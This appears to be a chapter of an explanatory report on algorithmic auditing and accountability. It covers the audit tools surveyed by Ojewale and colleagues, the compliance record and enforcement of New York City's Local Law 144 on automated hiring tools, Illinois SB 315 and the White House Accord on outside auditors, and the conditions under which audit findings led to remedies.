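Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, looked at what auditors have to work with. They collected 390 tools, from software to checklists, and interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools. They classified 184 tools as help with setting standards and 116 as help with measuring performance. Only 13 supported advocacy and two helped auditors communicate their results. (A table in the paper gives slightly different numbers, and some tools appear to count under more than one heading.)

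The shortage does not prove that better tools would produce more remedies. A campaigner who wants a city to drop an algorithm may need a lawyer and a journalist more than new software. The auditors also mentioned a lack of money, and one said that "it should be as important to design the consequences and penalties" as to design the audit. In an earlier survey of auditors, more than 65 percent said the audited organisation had not committed to fixing problems within a set time.

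Some gaps would be easy to fill. Ojewale and colleagues found no public register of audit reports, so a journalist or regulator who wants to compare audits has to find them one by one. The auditors they interviewed also worried about being sued for collecting data from outside the companies they audit. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data that users donated.

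### New York City's mandatory audits

A law can create some of the missing consequences by requiring companies to commission audits and publish the results. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, is the earliest test of this for commercial algorithms.

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and must publish the results on their websites. They must also tell candidates that they use such a tool. The audit compares groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. Its main measure is the impact ratio:

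impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 white men and 36 of 100 Black women to the next round, and no group has a higher pass rate than white men. The impact ratio for Black women is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.72, change nothing and still comply.

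The city's rules also leave many decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer may leave out data from certain periods if it discloses the omission.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the most thorough early check. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to half an hour each. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers, which left them with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Fourteen of the audit reports came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City.

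It would be easy to conclude that 95 percent of employers broke the law, but a missing audit has several possible explanations. The researchers list seven, which differ in what they imply:

| Possible explanation | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
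| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to publish it | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the documents where nobody could find them | Possibly |

An outsider cannot tell these apart, and the researchers call the result "null compliance". The definition of a covered tool makes the problem worse. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers rent the same program, and one gives its score more weight than the interview while the other gives them equal weight, only the first needs an audit. Nobody outside the second company can check how it weighs them. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law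 did not apply to them.

The published results are also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. But according to *Null Compliance*, auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

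Employers have a financial reason to withhold audit results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a published ratio of 0.72 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs more. Reports are also allowed to omit groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. That rule prevents misleading results from small samples, but it removed about a fifth of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

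At first the city relied on complaints to find violations. But a candidate who receives no notice may not know that a tool scored them, so employers who ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract a complaint. When *Null Compliance* was published, its researchers knew of no complaint to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement of Local Law 144. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to AI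 Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*. These breaches were unproven, but the difference suggests that the department was missing many problems. It has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, but at least one employer told the researchers that it had complied by no longer using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. Whether this helped candidates depends on how fairly the company's human recruiters chose, which no law required it to measure.

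### Audit duties for AI developers

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require large developers of the most capable AI models to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028.

The federal government has used voluntary agreements. In September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

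| | Local Law 144 | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
| Who needs an audit | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Large developers of the most capable models | Six named companies |
| Timetable | Every year since July 2023 | Every year from 2028 | Auditors hired by the end of 2026 |

Both newer schemes avoid one weakness of New York's law. Employers usually rent their hiring tools, and neither they nor their auditors can normally see the supplier's code or training data. Illinois and the White House deal with the companies that build the models, and those companies can give auditors access to them. These companies are also few and mostly well known, so a missing audit should be much easier to notice than among thousands of employers.

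Under the Accord, the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the government's minimum standards for internal controls, which is 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, an auditor may have little to measure a company against except the company's own policies. Google's privacy assessments suggested perfect compliance because they measured the company that way. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators on terms they negotiated, and it's unclear whether those arrangements would satisfy the Accord. A company that failed to hire an auditor on time would be breaking a promise to the White House, but it would not be acting illegally.

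Illinois has more time to prepare, with 18 months between the law's signing and the start of 2028. It can also learn from New York that requiring audits achieves little if the regulator can't recognise a bad one. The state will need staff who can read a technical report and ask for the evidence behind it.

Neither scheme is likely to do much for someone treated unfairly by a hiring tool or a benefits algorithm. The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) groups the Illinois law with the New York State and California laws, which deal with safety frameworks and serious incidents. A law about large developers would not cover an employer's use of a small scoring program.

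### Where findings led to remedies

In the successful cases, critics could usually point to a named system, an identifiable owner and a result that people without technical training could understand, such as a face the software got wrong or a cut in someone's hours of care. New York's audit reports, by contrast, gave tables of ratios with so little explanation that the researchers doubted any applicant could use them to decide whether to apply.

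The owner also had something to lose. Microsoft and IBM competed for the same customers, British ministers faced angry students and their parents, and Idaho faced a judge. Where nobody could put pressure on the owner, good evidence often had little effect. Zoom users had complained that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, but the company did not respond until one post went viral. Going to court does not guarantee a quick result, as the long wait for a ruling on CNAF's scoring shows.

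Change was more likely when the owner could easily stop or repair the system. A charity can switch off a chatbot in a day, and LAION could take its list of links offline at once, but Arkansas had to find another way to assign care to everyone who depended on the algorithm's decisions. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners plan and budget for a replacement before they start, which would also make it harder for an agency to argue in court that it cannot manage without the algorithm.

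Compensation and corrected decisions required more than a finding about the system. In most cases where people received either, they had gone to court or protested in large numbers. The system's owner also had to know whom it had harmed. Exam boards could issue new grades because they had a record of every student, and Idaho knew whose budgets it had cut. Published code, training data and model cards do not list the people a system has harmed. An employer could reconsider the people its hiring tool had wrongly rejected only if it had kept their applications.
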